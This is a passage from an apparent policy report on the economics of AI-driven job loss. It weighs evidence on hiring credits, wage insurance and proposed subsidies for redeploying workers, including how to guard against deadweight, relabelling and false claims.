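Sweden tried a broader subsidy between 2007 and 2009, cutting employers' payroll tax on young workers from about 31 to 15 per cent of pay. This made them roughly 12 per cent cheaper to employ. In *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* (2019), Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim found that youth employment rose by 2 to 3 percentage points. Young workers' pay did not rise relative to that of slightly older colleagues, though firms with many young staff raised everyone's pay.

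The Swedish tax cut applied to existing jobs as well as new ones, so much of it subsidised jobs that would have existed anyway. Suppose 60 of every 100 young people would have worked without the tax cut, and it added 2.5 more. The government would then give up 12 per cent of the labour cost of 62.5 people to create 2.5 jobs, or about three years' labour cost for each extra year of work.

The American Work Opportunity Tax Credit, which Congress created in 1996, targeted much narrower groups, such as veterans, welfare recipients and people with felony convictions. For most groups it paid employers 40 per cent of the first $6,000 of wages, or up to $2,400, which is 8 per cent of a $30,000 salary. Employers could apply up to 28 days after the worker started, so a company could hire as usual and then check whether any new staff qualified. Sarah Hamersma, who studied the credit in Wisconsin, found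 low take-up and no meaningful lasting effect on employment.

Narrow targeting can even hurt the people it is meant to help. In an experiment in Dayton, Ohio, in the early 1980s, welfare recipients received vouchers that entitled employers to a subsidy for hiring them. Gary Burtless found that 13 per cent of them got jobs, compared with 21 per cent of similar people without vouchers. Employers probably took the voucher as a warning about the applicant. The French credit carried no such stigma because it covered any low-paid hire at a small firm.

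German hiring subsidies are also narrowly targeted but much larger, paying up to half the wage of people who are hard to place, including the long-term unemployed, older jobseekers and people with severe disabilities. When the subsidy ends, the employer has to keep the worker for the same length of time without it. This makes it less attractive to hire someone only for the subsidy.

Unterhofer and Wunsch (2022), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Active Labour Market Policies*, studied how these subsidies affected employment in whole local labour markets from 2005 to 2018. This accounts for jobs that other workers lose, which studies of participants alone miss. Germany's 156 employment agencies choose their own mix of programmes, and their boundaries often cut across commuting areas. The researchers could therefore predict each area's mix from what the same agencies did outside it, where the area's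 own conditions should have had little influence.

Hiring subsidies raised overall employment, while short courses and longer vocational training had no detectable effect on it. When the share of unemployed people receiving hiring subsidies rose by 10 percentage points, the share of workers in unsubsidised jobs eventually rose by 3 points, with the largest gains among people over 50.

That effect is surprisingly large. If 6 per cent of workers are unemployed, a tenth of them make up only 0.6 per cent of the workforce, so about five people would have to enter ordinary work for each person on a subsidy at any one time. New people join the programme every few months, which could explain part of the effect's size. Even so, the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

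### How wage insurance works

When wage insurance covers half the pay gap,

yearly payment = ½ × (old pay − new pay)

up to a cap. A worker who falls from $70,000 to $50,000 loses $20,000 a year and gets $10,000 of it back.

The United States ran a scheme of this kind within Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) describes its rules. It paid workers aged 50 or over up to half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years, with a maximum total of $10,000. The new job could not pay more than $50,000.

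Under these rules, the worker in the example would use up her entitlement in the first year. Her income would be $60,000 that year and $50,000 the next, so the scheme would cover a quarter of her two-year loss. If she found a job at $52,000 instead, she would get no subsidy, and her first-year income would be $8,000 lower than in the $50,000 job. This gives workers a strong reason to stay under the ceiling, although Hyman and colleagues found no sign that workers' new pay clustered just below it.

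The two years of wage insurance started when the worker found a job or when her unemployment insurance ran out, whichever came first. If her unemployment benefits ended after six months and she found work after a year, she had 18 months left.

A subsidy that covers part of the gap between a worker's old and new wages makes low offers more attractive. Without it, a displaced worker who earned $70,000 might turn down a $45,000 job and keep looking. If the subsidy covers half the gap, the same job brings in $57,500 until the payments stop. That gives her more reason to look for work, and it may also lead her to accept a lower wage and still be in a poor job when the payments end. However, employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work for a long time, so returning early may get her a better wage.

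### What it did for displaced Americans

Hyman and colleagues followed 76,500 workers who had left about 1,000 firms, and compared those just over 50 with those just under. Both groups could get retraining and longer unemployment benefits, but only the older group could choose wage insurance. Two years after losing their jobs, workers just over 50 were 8.8 percentage points more likely to be employed than those just under 50.

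Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, the age limit for wage insurance, which leads some people to stop working. To account for this, the researchers looked at workers whose applications for trade assistance the government had refused. In that group, people just over 50 were 7.7 percentage points less likely to be working than people just under 50. Subtracting this gap from the original result nearly doubles the estimated effect of wage insurance.

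About half of the larger estimate therefore depends on whether the refused workers are a fair comparison. Some evidence suggests that they are. Disability rules loosen again at 55, when wage insurance rules do not change, and employment among approved workers fell at that age by about as much as it had among refused workers at 50.

In the researchers' preferred estimates, access to wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, but the effect disappeared by the fourth. Workers with access found their next job about three months sooner and earned $18,260 more over four years, not counting the insurance payments. Those who just missed the age limit earned $68,630 over the same period.

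Workers eligible for wage insurance do not seem to have taken worse jobs. Their starting pay was no lower, they stayed as long, and their new employers were of similar size and age. Wage insurance also did not move them into growing industries, as its early supporters had hoped it would. About 63 per cent of the workers who just missed the age limit changed industry within three years, and eligible workers were no more likely to do so. Younger workers might respond differently, because they have more years to benefit from learning a new trade than people do at 50.

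These gains are large for a scheme that few people used. About half of eligible workers received any trade assistance, and at most a quarter of the 50-year-olds among them received wage insurance, which makes at most about one eligible worker in eight. The share should be higher in the main sample, which includes only firms where the researchers expected high take-up. The offer must have changed the behaviour of many people who never collected a payment. This is possible, because someone who knows that a low wage would be topped up may search harder and then find a job that pays as well as the old one. But a survey found that only 53 per cent of eligible workers knew about the scheme.

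The researchers' own model of job search also predicts a smaller reduction in time out of work, about half a quarter compared with a full quarter in the data. The gap is within the margin of error, but the true effect is probably smaller than the central estimate.

Even so, the scheme appears to have saved the government money. Hyman and colleagues calculate that the government gained $10,818 per eligible worker over four years from higher tax receipts and lower spending on unemployment benefits. Payments cost about $2,970 per eligible worker, and administration cost $149. The gain would still exceed the cost if the true effects were half as large.

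In an earlier study of the same programme, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) used records from Virginia. They also found higher employment in the short run, but concluded that wage insurance and retraining may have similar effects in the long run.

This evidence is more relevant to automation than most research on retention subsidies, because the workers' old jobs had usually disappeared permanently. Many of their firms closed soon after applying for trade assistance. But other employers were still hiring, and about 80 per cent of workers just under the age limit found another job within four years. Wage insurance helped people return to work sooner but did not detectably increase the number who ever returned. If AI lowers demand for labour across many occupations at once, workers who return sooner may just take jobs that other displaced workers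 would have had.

The programme was also too small to affect the wider labour market. Fewer than 0.3 per cent of new unemployment claimants were eligible for wage insurance, and employers did not know who they were. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), by the same three researchers, warns that employers might offer lower wages if they knew that many applicants would receive a top-up. In a national scheme, some of the money could therefore end up with employers.

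### Why Canada and Germany saw smaller effects

Canada tested a more generous offer in the 1990s. *Testing a Financial Incentive to Promote Re-employment among Displaced Workers* (Bloom, Schwartz and colleagues, 2001) evaluated the Earnings Supplement Project, which offered displaced workers in five cities 75 per cent of the gap between their old and new pay for two years. A lottery decided who got the offer, so the comparison is more reliable than the American one. The effects were modest, few people took up the supplement, and the sample was small.

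To qualify for the supplement, workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. Bloom and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was finding a suitable one in time. SRDC's *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project* describes focus groups held about halfway through that period. The workers were anxious to get back to work and saw the supplement as an attractive cushion, but most had concluded that the job market was tough.

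Evidence from the United States suggests that Canada's 26-week deadline for finding a job mattered. More than 40 per cent of eligible Americans who found a job took longer than that, so the Canadian rule would have excluded them. The United States had the same deadline in its pilot scheme before 2009, and few workers received payments then either.

Germany's Entgeltsicherung, or pay protection, was for displaced workers aged 50 or over. It paid half the gap between their old and new pay in the first year and 30 per cent in the second, but workers had to apply before starting the new job. Hyman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told eligible people about the scheme. This raised awareness but hardly increased take-up, and the estimated effects on employment were too imprecise to be much use. Other German studies found that the scheme had minimal effects, that job placement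 staff took little interest in it, and that workers had trouble getting approval for jobs outside collective agreements.

| Scheme | Share of the pay gap | Main conditions | Measured effect on employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, from 2009 | Up to 50% for up to two years, $10,000 in total | Aged 50 or over, job lost to trade, new pay of $50,000 or less | 8 to 17 points higher in the first two years |
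| Canada, Earnings Supplement Project | 75% for two years | Full-time job within 26 weeks | Modest |
| Germany, Entgeltsicherung | 50% in the first year, 30% in the second | Aged 50 or over, application before starting the job | Minimal or unclear |

The Canadian and German results are mainly evidence against deadlines and difficult applications. They don't show that wage insurance fails when people can easily get it. But they leave one American programme as the main evidence for large effects, with some support from the Self-Sufficiency Project, a Canadian scheme for people leaving welfare. The project paid half the gap between a worker's earnings and a fixed target, and gave people a year to find full-time work. Hyman and colleagues report that its effects were very similar to those they found in the United States, and that it also paid for itself.

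### Proposals for workers displaced by AI

The idea of extending wage insurance to office workers predates language models. Brainard, Warren and Litan (2005) proposed a national programme in *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring*, when companies were starting to move white-collar jobs abroad. In 2026, Robert Litan, an economist at the Brookings Institution, published *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, which sets out the details and costs of a scheme to protect workers from disruption by AI.

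If recipients claimed as much as they did in the trade programme, about $5,600 each on average, wage insurance for a million people would cost roughly $5.6 billion before any savings. The savings are harder to predict. Workers in the trade programme could draw unemployment benefits for up to three years while they trained, so the government saved money whenever one of them returned to work early. Most Americans lose their benefits after 26 weeks, so when someone takes a job in the tenth month instead of the thirteenth, the government collects more tax but saves nothing on benefits.

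Officials running a scheme for workers displaced by AI would also have to decide whose job loss counts. Under trade assistance, government investigators had to establish whether imports or offshoring had caused a layoff. Hyman and colleagues note that the investigators needed considerable discretion to distinguish the effects of trade from those of automation. Determining whether a layoff was caused by AI, high interest rates or a lost contract would be at least as hard. Covering everyone who loses a job and takes a worse-paid one would avoid the problem but cost more.

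Other proposals combine wage insurance with other support. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* would create federal wage insurance for mid- and late-career workers, because retraining may not restore their lost income, and would expand unemployment insurance. *Resilient by Design* would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance, and would add an income guarantee if unemployment became high and persistent. Anthropic recommends wage insurance while unemployment is still around 5 per cent, though it calls the Canadian and German evidence less encouraging. Introducing it early makes sense because it is most useful while there are still jobs to move to.

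### Graduates looking for a first job

Of these two tools, only a hiring credit can help a graduate who has never had a job. Sweden's tax cut suggests that employers hire more young people when employing them costs less. But neither the Swedish nor the French study was about junior analysts or programmers, whose pay is usually well above any legal minimum. If their pay is more flexible than that of the workers studied, more of a credit would go into higher salaries and less into new jobs.

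A temporary credit could work if the cost of training is what stops employers from hiring beginners. Suppose a graduate costs an insurer $60,000 a year but produces work worth only $45,000 in her first year, because software now handles the simple claims that beginners used to process. From the second year, her work is worth $70,000. The insurer loses $15,000 in the first year and needs another year and a half to recover it. If it fears she will leave before then, it may not hire her. A first-year credit of $15,000 removes that risk, and she gets the experience that makes her work worth more than she costs.

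If AI can also do the work of an experienced clerk for much less than $60,000, the same credit buys only one year of employment, because the insurer has no reason to keep her in the second year and may prefer to replace her with another subsidised graduate. The German rule requiring employers to keep workers after the subsidy ends would prevent this, but it would also put off employers who are unsure how many clerks they will need.

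Deadweight would be high in either case, because companies still hire many graduates. Suppose hiring in exposed occupations is 19 per cent below where it would otherwise be, the same shortfall as in young people's employment there. Even if a $15,000 credit closed the whole gap, 81 of every 100 subsidised graduates would have been hired without it, and each additional hire would cost about $79,000, more than an employer spends on a graduate in the first year. The government could limit the credit to graduates who have searched for six months without success. This would cut the cost but might stigmatise them among employers, as the Dayton vouchers did.

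### Well-paid office workers

The American scheme would do little for well-paid staff. Suppose an analyst loses a $150,000 job and finds one at $90,000. Half her loss is $30,000 a year, but she would receive nothing because her new pay is above the $50,000 ceiling. Without that ceiling, the $10,000 cap would still limit her payment to 8 per cent of the $120,000 she loses over two years. A payment that small is unlikely to affect how hard she searches or which offer she accepts.

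Paying her half the gap without a cap would cost $60,000. Suppose she pays a quarter of her new salary in tax and would otherwise draw $500 a week in unemployment benefits. The government then gains about $4,000 for each month she works instead of drawing benefits, and $1,900 for each month she works after those benefits would have run out. A $10,000 payment would pay for itself if it brought workers like her back two and a half months sooner on average. The $60,000 payment would have to bring them back more than two years sooner, and few people with her skills stay out of work that long.

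She also has more savings to live on while she searches than most displaced workers do. If another six months of searching would get her back to $130,000, a subsidy that leads her to take a $90,000 job sooner could leave her worse off. The American study found no such harm, but few of its workers can have been in the analyst's position, since they had earned about $45,000 a year on average and only 17 per cent had a college degree. Its results did not differ detectably by education, which is mildly reassuring for ordinary office staff like the claims clerk.

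## How would a subsidy tied to AI-related roles work?

A subsidy tied to AI-related roles could help workers before they lose their jobs, whereas hiring credits and wage insurance help only afterward. For example, it could pay an insurer to retrain a claims clerk as a fraud investigator when software takes over her claims. "AI-related" can refer to the job she is losing, her move within the company or a new job that involves AI, and the proposals differ in which of these they would pay for.

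### Three things a subsidy could pay for

A government could subsidise jobs that AI is likely to take over, but it would first have to identify them. South Korea is building tools that could help. In July 2026 its government published its first statutory plan for protecting employment during industrial change. NewsTomato's *AI발 일자리 충격에…성과공유형 성장펀드 '6000억 추가' 조성* (2026) reports that the plan includes AI training for a million people and a Korean index of exposure to AI. Financial News' *'AI Shock' Job Dashboard to Be Launched* (2026) describes an early warning system with a dashboard on AI and jobs in each industry. The government is also discussing a form of wage insurance, according to Seoul Shinmun's *AI발 실업 쓰나미, ‘임금보험’으로 대응한다* (2026).

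A subsidy could instead pay for redeployment, or moving workers to substantially different roles with the same employer. Anthropic's proposed tax credit would do this, but the proposal is only a few lines long and doesn't specify a rate, a duration or a test for whether a role is substantially different.

Singapore already pays for redeployment through its Career Conversion Programmes. GoBusiness' *Career Conversion Programmes* describes a version for companies that are transforming their business and whose staff are at risk of redundancy. The company submits its transformation plan for evaluation and trains the workers for new or redesigned jobs. While they train, the government pays up to 70 per cent of their salary, or up to 90 per cent if they are 40 or over. MyCareersFuture, a government jobs site, puts the programmes' total at 37,000 workers in five years. That includes people hired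 from outside the companies, so the number redeployed must be smaller.

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* would offer employers grants for keeping workers, redeploying them or helping them move to jobs elsewhere. It would cover any worker whose job the employer expects to be materially affected by AI or another emerging technology. The bill sets no amounts or rates. States and local workforce boards would distribute the money, and the scheme would end after five years.

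Other subsidies are for jobs that use or build AI. Congressman Sam Liccardo's SKILL Act would give employers that support training programmes $2,500 for each student who finishes and another $2,500 for each graduate they hire, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New bill would reward companies for training and hiring the human workforce* (2026). Its $500 million a year in credits could cover both payments for at most 100,000 people a year. South Korea offers start-ups up to 200 million won if they hire graduates of the government's AI courses, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Startups Tackle Key Issues with AI Talent* (2026).

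The *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, would give employers a tax credit for 30 per cent of the cost of teaching existing staff about AI, up to $2,500 per worker per year. The cost includes wages during the course, so an employer would reach the limit for a worker on $70,000 after a little over six weeks of training, even if the course were free. The employer could keep the credit even if it dismissed the worker after the training.

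| Scheme | What the employer does | Payment | Condition on keeping the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tax credit (proposal) | Redeploys staff when it adopts AI | Not specified | Must retain her, for an unspecified time |
| Warner bill | Keeps, redeploys or helps place workers whose jobs AI affects | Not specified | Targets in an agreement with the labour secretary |
| AI Workforce Training Act (bill) | Trains staff in AI | 30% of costs, up to $2,500 per worker per year | None |
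| SKILL Act (bill) | Supports training and hires graduates | $2,500 for training, $2,500 for hiring | None reported |
| Singapore's conversion programmes (running) | Trains staff or new hires for a different job | 70% or 90% of salary during training | Contract of at least a year |

Few proposals in Congress would pay for redeployment. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and work introduced in the year to mid-March 2026, which mainly fund better data and training. Training was still the most common approach in October, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly's bill combines training with paid work that leads to a credential, according to a supporter in his office's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). Representative Greg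 Casar has proposed that the government fund jobs in construction, child care and elder care if AI causes mass unemployment, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026).

### Why it is hard to blame AI for a job loss

Suppose an insurer has 100 claims clerks. It loses a contract that accounted for 20 per cent of its claims. In the same year it installs software that lets each clerk handle 25 per cent more claims. It now needs 80 ÷ 1.25 = 64 clerks, so it dismisses 36.

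Suppose an insurer with 100 clerks loses a contract, installs AI software and dismisses 36 of them. If it had only lost the contract, it would have needed 80 clerks, so the software eliminated 16 jobs. But if it had only installed the software, it would also have needed 80 clerks, and the software would have eliminated 20 jobs. AI's share of the 36 dismissals is therefore 44 or 56 per cent, depending on which comparison officials choose. Officials cannot tell from any record which of the 36 clerks lost their jobs because of AI. The insurer may even have bought the software because it lost the contract and had to cut costs.

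Real cases are harder still, because officials don't know these numbers. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) notes that every tracker of AI's effects on jobs relies on indirect signs, such as layoffs in exposed occupations. Companies' own explanations are not much more reliable. Critics have accused some of "AI washing", which means blaming AI for layoffs that resulted from earlier over-hiring.

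Companies with 100 or more employees already have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Under one draft federal bill, they would also have to state in the notice whether AI was a "substantial factor", estimate the percentage of job losses due to it and describe any attempt to retrain the workers, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*. Employers would only need to make the estimate in good faith, which may be enough for statistics. But if a subsidy depended on what they reported, companies would have a reason to blame AI whenever they could. The notices also wouldn't cover graduates who were never hired.

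Under the Warner bill, workers would not have to show that AI was the sole or main cause of their employment problems. The labour secretary would choose priority groups using indicators such as unemployment claims, wage records, employment trends by occupation and entry-level hiring. These groups include people on unemployment benefits, workers whose hours or pay have fallen a lot, and recent graduates facing weak hiring.

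This is much easier to run than the investigations that trade assistance required. It also means the scheme will help people whose jobs disappeared because of high interest rates or a lost contract. That hardly matters for a worker who needs training, since her need is the same whatever the cause.

To get an employer grant, a company has to describe how AI or another emerging technology is changing job design or staffing needs, and a worker counts if the company expects her job to be materially affected. By late 2026 a company could truthfully write that about most of its office staff, including many it never planned to dismiss. Even if the indicators show that claims clerks as a group are in difficulty, they can't show whether a particular insurer would have kept its clerks without a grant.

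### Defining the old job and the new one

A national list of exposed occupations is simple to use, because an employer can look up whether a clerk qualifies. But exposure measures what AI could do and is a poor guide to who will lose a job. In the payroll data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, total employment in the most exposed occupations has risen since ChatGPT appeared. A subsidy for everyone in those occupations would go mostly to people in no immediate danger of losing their jobs.

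For a redeployment subsidy, officials could check whether the worker's old job has shrunk. The insurer's records should show how many claims each clerk handled before and after the software arrived, and how many the software now settles alone. If a clerk's caseload has fallen by half and the software now settles the other half, her old job has clearly shrunk. This takes more paperwork than a list of eligible occupations, but nobody has to forecast which occupations AI will change.

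The subsidy also has to define which new jobs qualify. If a job only has to involve AI, nearly every office job will soon qualify. Singapore instead pays for moves into what it calls growth job roles, which have good long-term prospects given how each industry is likely to change. e2i's *Career Conversion Programme*, published by the training and job-placement institute of Singapore's trade union congress, says officials identify these roles sector by sector. This approach is more useful to the clerk, who needs a job that will last and may not care whether it involves AI. But officials have to keep the list up to date, because a role that looked safe two years ago may not be safe now.

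### Setting a headcount baseline

A company can redeploy workers and still cut jobs. Suppose the insurer moves 60 clerks into customer service and dismisses 60 customer service staff to make room. Employment falls by 60, as it would have if the insurer had dismissed the clerks instead.

The government could prevent this by paying only companies whose total headcount doesn't fall, but that rule would be too strict. If software takes over the work of 100 clerks and the insurer has new roles for 60 of them, its headcount will fall by 40 even if it moves all 60 into those roles. It would lose the subsidy for all 60, and might then dismiss all 100.

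A better rule would subtract one subsidised worker for every dismissal outside the department being automated. The insurer that replaced its customer service staff would get nothing, and the one that found places for 60 of its 100 clerks would be paid for all 60. Officials would need to count staff across all of a company's subsidiaries, including agency workers and people whose fixed-term contracts it lets lapse. Otherwise the company could make its cuts there and keep the full subsidy.

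None of the current schemes appears to go this far. The AI Workforce Training Act has no headcount condition, and neither do the eligibility rules that e2i lists. Under the Warner bill, each employer and the labour secretary would instead agree on targets for keeping, redeploying or placing workers in a "workforce transition compact". The targets can reflect differences between companies, but the employer will know far more than the secretary about how many people it would have kept anyway.

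### Proving that the worker moved

Relabelling means giving an unchanged job a new title to collect the subsidy. For example, an employer may rename a claims clerk an "AI claims supervisor" without changing the clerk's duties.

Some honest cases are also hard to judge. Suppose the software now drafts every decision and the clerk checks it. She uses a new tool and may have taken a course, but she reads the same forms and applies the same rules. Singapore accepts redesigned jobs as well as new ones. This makes sense for workers, since a changed job in a familiar department is often the easiest move, but it also makes relabelling harder to detect.

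One possible test is whether the worker spends at least half her time on tasks that she did not do before. An employer could show this with her old and new job descriptions, her training record and her system logs. Officials should also ask the worker, because a manager can easily rewrite job descriptions but would find it much harder to get dozens of workers to confirm a move that never happened.

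Under the Warner bill, employers would have to consult the workers covered by a grant, report how those workers' jobs changed, and meet agreed standards for the pay and benefits of workers they redeploy. Without the pay standard, a company could move a clerk to a much worse job and collect money for it. Singapore requires pay in line with the market rate for the new job, which may be less than the clerk earned before.

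The bill would also fund states to collect job titles, hours and work locations alongside their wage records. An official could then see that a clerk's title had changed while her pay, hours and workplace had not. This would help the official decide which claims to check first, though it would not prove relabelling.

### What 60 redeployments would cost

Suppose the insurer redeploys 60 workers who earn $70,000 each, and the government gives it a credit worth 20 per cent of their pay for one year:

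60 × $70,000 × 20% = $840,000

If all 60 would otherwise have lost their jobs, the cost is $14,000 per worker. But the insurer has vacancies to fill and knows these people, so it would probably have kept some of them anyway. If it would have redeployed 35 without the credit, the credit was responsible for only 25 moves:

$840,000 ÷ 25 = $33,600 per extra job

Now suppose the insurer also relabels 20 other workers and claims for them. The bill rises by $280,000 to $1.12 million, and the number of people it actually helped stays at 25:

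$1,120,000 ÷ 25 = $44,800 per extra job

In this example, deadweight adds $19,600 to the cost per job and relabelling adds $11,200. Good inspectors can stop relabelling, but they can do little about the 35 genuine moves that would have happened anyway, because their paperwork looks the same as that of the 25 that would not have.

The cost per extra job depends heavily on how many moves would have happened anyway. If that number were 50 instead of 35, each extra job would cost $84,000 even without relabelling, more than the worker's salary. The number could well be that high, because companies that find redeployment easy are the most likely to apply.

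An "extra job" here means that one of the insurer's existing workers kept a job there, not that the economy has one more job. If the clerk fills a vacancy for a fraud investigator, somebody outside the company doesn't get it. Redeployment helps both the clerk and the employer when employers can't find enough investigators, but it mostly changes who gets the job when hundreds of people apply for each vacancy.

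### Choosing the rate, the cap and the taper

A subsidy that keeps a clerk in a job AI can do has to cover everything the employer would gain by replacing her. To get the employer to move her to a job it needs a person to do, the subsidy only has to make her as attractive as an outside candidate.

Suppose that training her as an investigator, and waiting while she learns, costs the insurer $18,000, while dismissing her and hiring an experienced investigator costs $8,000 in severance and recruitment. Hiring the outsider saves $10,000, so a 10 per cent credit on $70,000, worth $7,000, won't change the insurer's decision, but a 20 per cent credit, worth $14,000, will. Cheaper AI doesn't widen this gap, as long as AI can't also investigate fraud. When the shock is persistent, redeployment is therefore a better use of public money than preserving the old job.

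Singapore's rates are far higher, but they apply only during training. The 70 per cent rate is capped at S$5,000 a month, and the 90 per cent rate at S$7,500. For a 45-year-old on S$7,000 a month who trains for six months, the government would pay S$37,800 at the 90 per cent rate. A 20 per cent credit would pay S$16,800 over a full year. Singapore's approach concentrates the money in the months when the worker is still learning, which is when the employer bears the costs. But because the employer pays only a tenth of her wage, it has less reason to avoid a pointless course or to end one promptly.

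Singapore also subsidises job redesign projects. A package announced in March 2026 covers half the cost at larger companies and 70 per cent at smaller ones, up to S$150,000 per company, according to Workforce Singapore's *Factsheet on Enterprise Workforce Transformation Package (EWTP)* (2026). Companies can spend the money on consultants, software and training for managers. This may help a small firm that has never redesigned a job, but it doesn't guarantee that any worker will move into a redesigned job.

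A cap on eligible pay keeps well-paid staff from using up the budget. Without one, a 20 per cent credit would pay $30,000 for an analyst on $150,000, though retraining her may cost little more than retraining a clerk. Limiting the credit to the first $70,000 of pay would reduce that to $14,000.

Anthropic's credit would last several years. At a constant 20 per cent for three years, it would cost $42,000 per worker, or $100,800 for each of the 25 workers who were redeployed because of it. If the rate fell from 20 per cent to 10 and then 5, it would cost $24,500 per worker, or $58,800 for each of those 25. A falling rate matches the employer's costs, since an investigator in her third year should be worth her full wage. If she is not, perhaps because AI can now investigate fraud too, the falling rate keeps the credit from becoming a long-term subsidy for another disappearing job.

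### Getting the money back

A company might redeploy a clerk, collect the credit and dismiss her the following month. Clawback rules let the government recover the money. A simple rule would require the employer to keep her for a year after the payments end, and to repay a share of the credit for each month short of that, unless she resigned or was guilty of misconduct.

The Warner bill requires every compact to include procedures for recovering grants from employers that fail to meet its requirements. Employers must set targets, but the bill doesn't make clear whether those that try and miss them have to repay. If they do, companies will set low targets, and otherwise the targets won't mean much. The bill also requires that its money add to, not replace, what employers already spend on their workforce. This is meant to prevent deadweight, but to enforce it officials would have to know what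 each company would otherwise have spent.

Delaying a payment is easier than recovering one. The government could pay half the credit when the clerk starts her new job and the other half after she has held it for a year. An insurer that has just cut its costs with AI can usually afford to wait, though a struggling manufacturer on short-time work might not survive the delay.

Employers should also have to register each planned move, and name the worker, before it happens. This would prevent late claims like those for the pandemic's Employee Retention Credit. Otherwise an insurance company, for example, could look back over three years, find many employees whose duties had changed at some point, and make up redeployments for them.

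Audits then have to make relabelling unprofitable. A false claim is worth $14,000 to the employer. If inspectors detect a share p of false claims and recover the money, the fine F on top must be at least

F = $14,000 × (1 − p)/p

To deter false claims, governments need a fine of $126,000 if they detect one in ten, but only $14,000 if they detect half. Very large fines would also discourage honest employers from applying, because it is hard to tell a redesigned job from a relabelled one. Governments will probably do better with moderate fines and more inspections, starting with claims where the worker's manager, pay and tasks seem unchanged.

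### Can officials pick the right jobs?

*Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, an article in the magazine The Argument, objects that nobody knows which occupations AI will threaten. About ten years ago, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people stop training as radiologists because AI would replace them, but radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. A wage or training subsidy for radiologists would have gone to people who did not need it. A subsidy for early-career workers could be similarly misdirected if AI turns out to mainly hurt mid-career workers. "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders," the article concludes, and it recommends improving unemployment insurance, which supports people from any occupation.

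This is a strong argument against subsidising jobs on a list of exposed occupations. Even with an accurate list, a government would know little about when those jobs will be affected, and a subsidy that starts five years early goes almost entirely to jobs that would have existed without it.

This objection is weaker against redeployment subsidies, which pay only when a particular company has changed a particular job. If hospitals don't replace their radiologists, they won't claim subsidies for redeploying them. The Warner bill's indicators also track past changes in hiring and pay, so its priorities could shift from graduates to older workers if the evidence did. The drawback is that many of the workers will already have lost their jobs by the time wage records show a decline.

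Somebody still has to choose the new job, and may choose badly. An insurer might move its clerks to a call centre a year before AI takes over the calls. With a 20 per cent credit, the insurer pays the other 80 per cent of their wages, so it has good reason to avoid this mistake. At Singapore's rates it has much less to lose, so officials need to judge the plan themselves.

Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, suggests identifying industries where AI is likely to displace few people and supporting them early, so that they can take in workers from elsewhere. This also depends on a forecast, but a mistake would probably do less harm. A government that wrongly expects AI to replace radiologists subsidises jobs that were safe, whereas if it trains too many electricians, they at least have a skill that employers use. A redeployment credit can't support these moves between industries, because few insurers need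 electricians. The government would need a hiring credit, or a grant for moving to another employer, which the Warner bill would allow.

### Weak companies and thriving ones

Anthropic warns that its retention credit could prop up unproductive companies, citing the Italian evidence on short-time work. A redeployment credit should instead attract companies that have new roles to offer. A translation agency that is losing its customers to AI has none, so it can't honestly claim the credit. But it might buy a cheap chatbot, call its translators "AI language editors" and claim a fifth of their wages, which is another reason to inspect such claims closely.

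Whether a subsidy is a tax credit or a grant also affects which companies it reaches. The AI Workforce Training Act would make its credit part of the general business credit, which companies subtract from the tax they owe. A company with no profits owes little or no tax, so it would get nothing immediately. A redeployment credit designed the same way would exclude most failing companies, but also start-ups that are not yet profitable, while grants would reach both.

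With the weak companies gone, most of the money would go to successful ones. They have the vacancies, the training departments and the staff to apply, but they are the most likely to have redeployed people without a subsidy. Strict conditions probably help explain why so few German workers have used the qualification allowance, but a government that relaxes such conditions to reach more workers should expect more deadweight.

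The credit might also speed up automation. In the example, the insurer receives $840,000 for redeploying 60 workers only if it first adopts AI that takes over their work. If the software would have saved it slightly less than it cost, the credit could make the purchase worthwhile. Anthropic sells AI to businesses, so it would stand to gain from faster adoption.

Singapore openly accepts the trade-off. HSEU, a Singaporean healthcare workers' union, describes a grant from the national trade union congress that covers up to 70 per cent of the cost of AI projects in return for benefits such as pay rises, skills allowances and career development plans. The unions expect more than 13,000 workers to benefit. Brookings reports that legislators in New York have proposed the reverse, with bills that would tax companies for replacing workers or deny those companies subsidies. The $14,000 credit pays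 the insurer $4,000 more than the $10,000 gap between the clerk and an outsider, or $240,000 a year for 60 workers. A government could reduce this excess by limiting the credit to the cost of retraining.

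## What do cash payments do for people who lose work?

If the insurer dismisses its claims clerk instead of redeploying her, she needs money to live on while she looks for work. Researchers have studied unemployment insurance and guaranteed income closely, but mostly among people whose occupations were not disappearing.

### Who gets unemployment insurance, and how much

American states pay unemployment benefits and largely decide who qualifies, for how much and for how long, while the federal government covers administrative costs, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Unemployment Insurance Holding the Line* explains. The clerk in the earlier example got half her pay for 26 weeks, or $13,000. She could claim for up to 30 weeks in Massachusetts but only 12 in Florida, Kentucky or North Carolina, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*.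 At the same weekly rate, 12 weeks would bring her $6,000. Some states also pay far less than half of wages, with Florida and Arizona replacing under 15 per cent of the weekly average. Germany pays 60 or 67 per cent of previous net pay, usually for up to a year.

Many of the people most exposed to AI can't claim unemployment insurance. The rules exclude graduates who have never had a job and many part-time workers, who have earned too little. A freelance translator who loses her clients to AI usually gets nothing either, because no employer has paid payroll tax for her.

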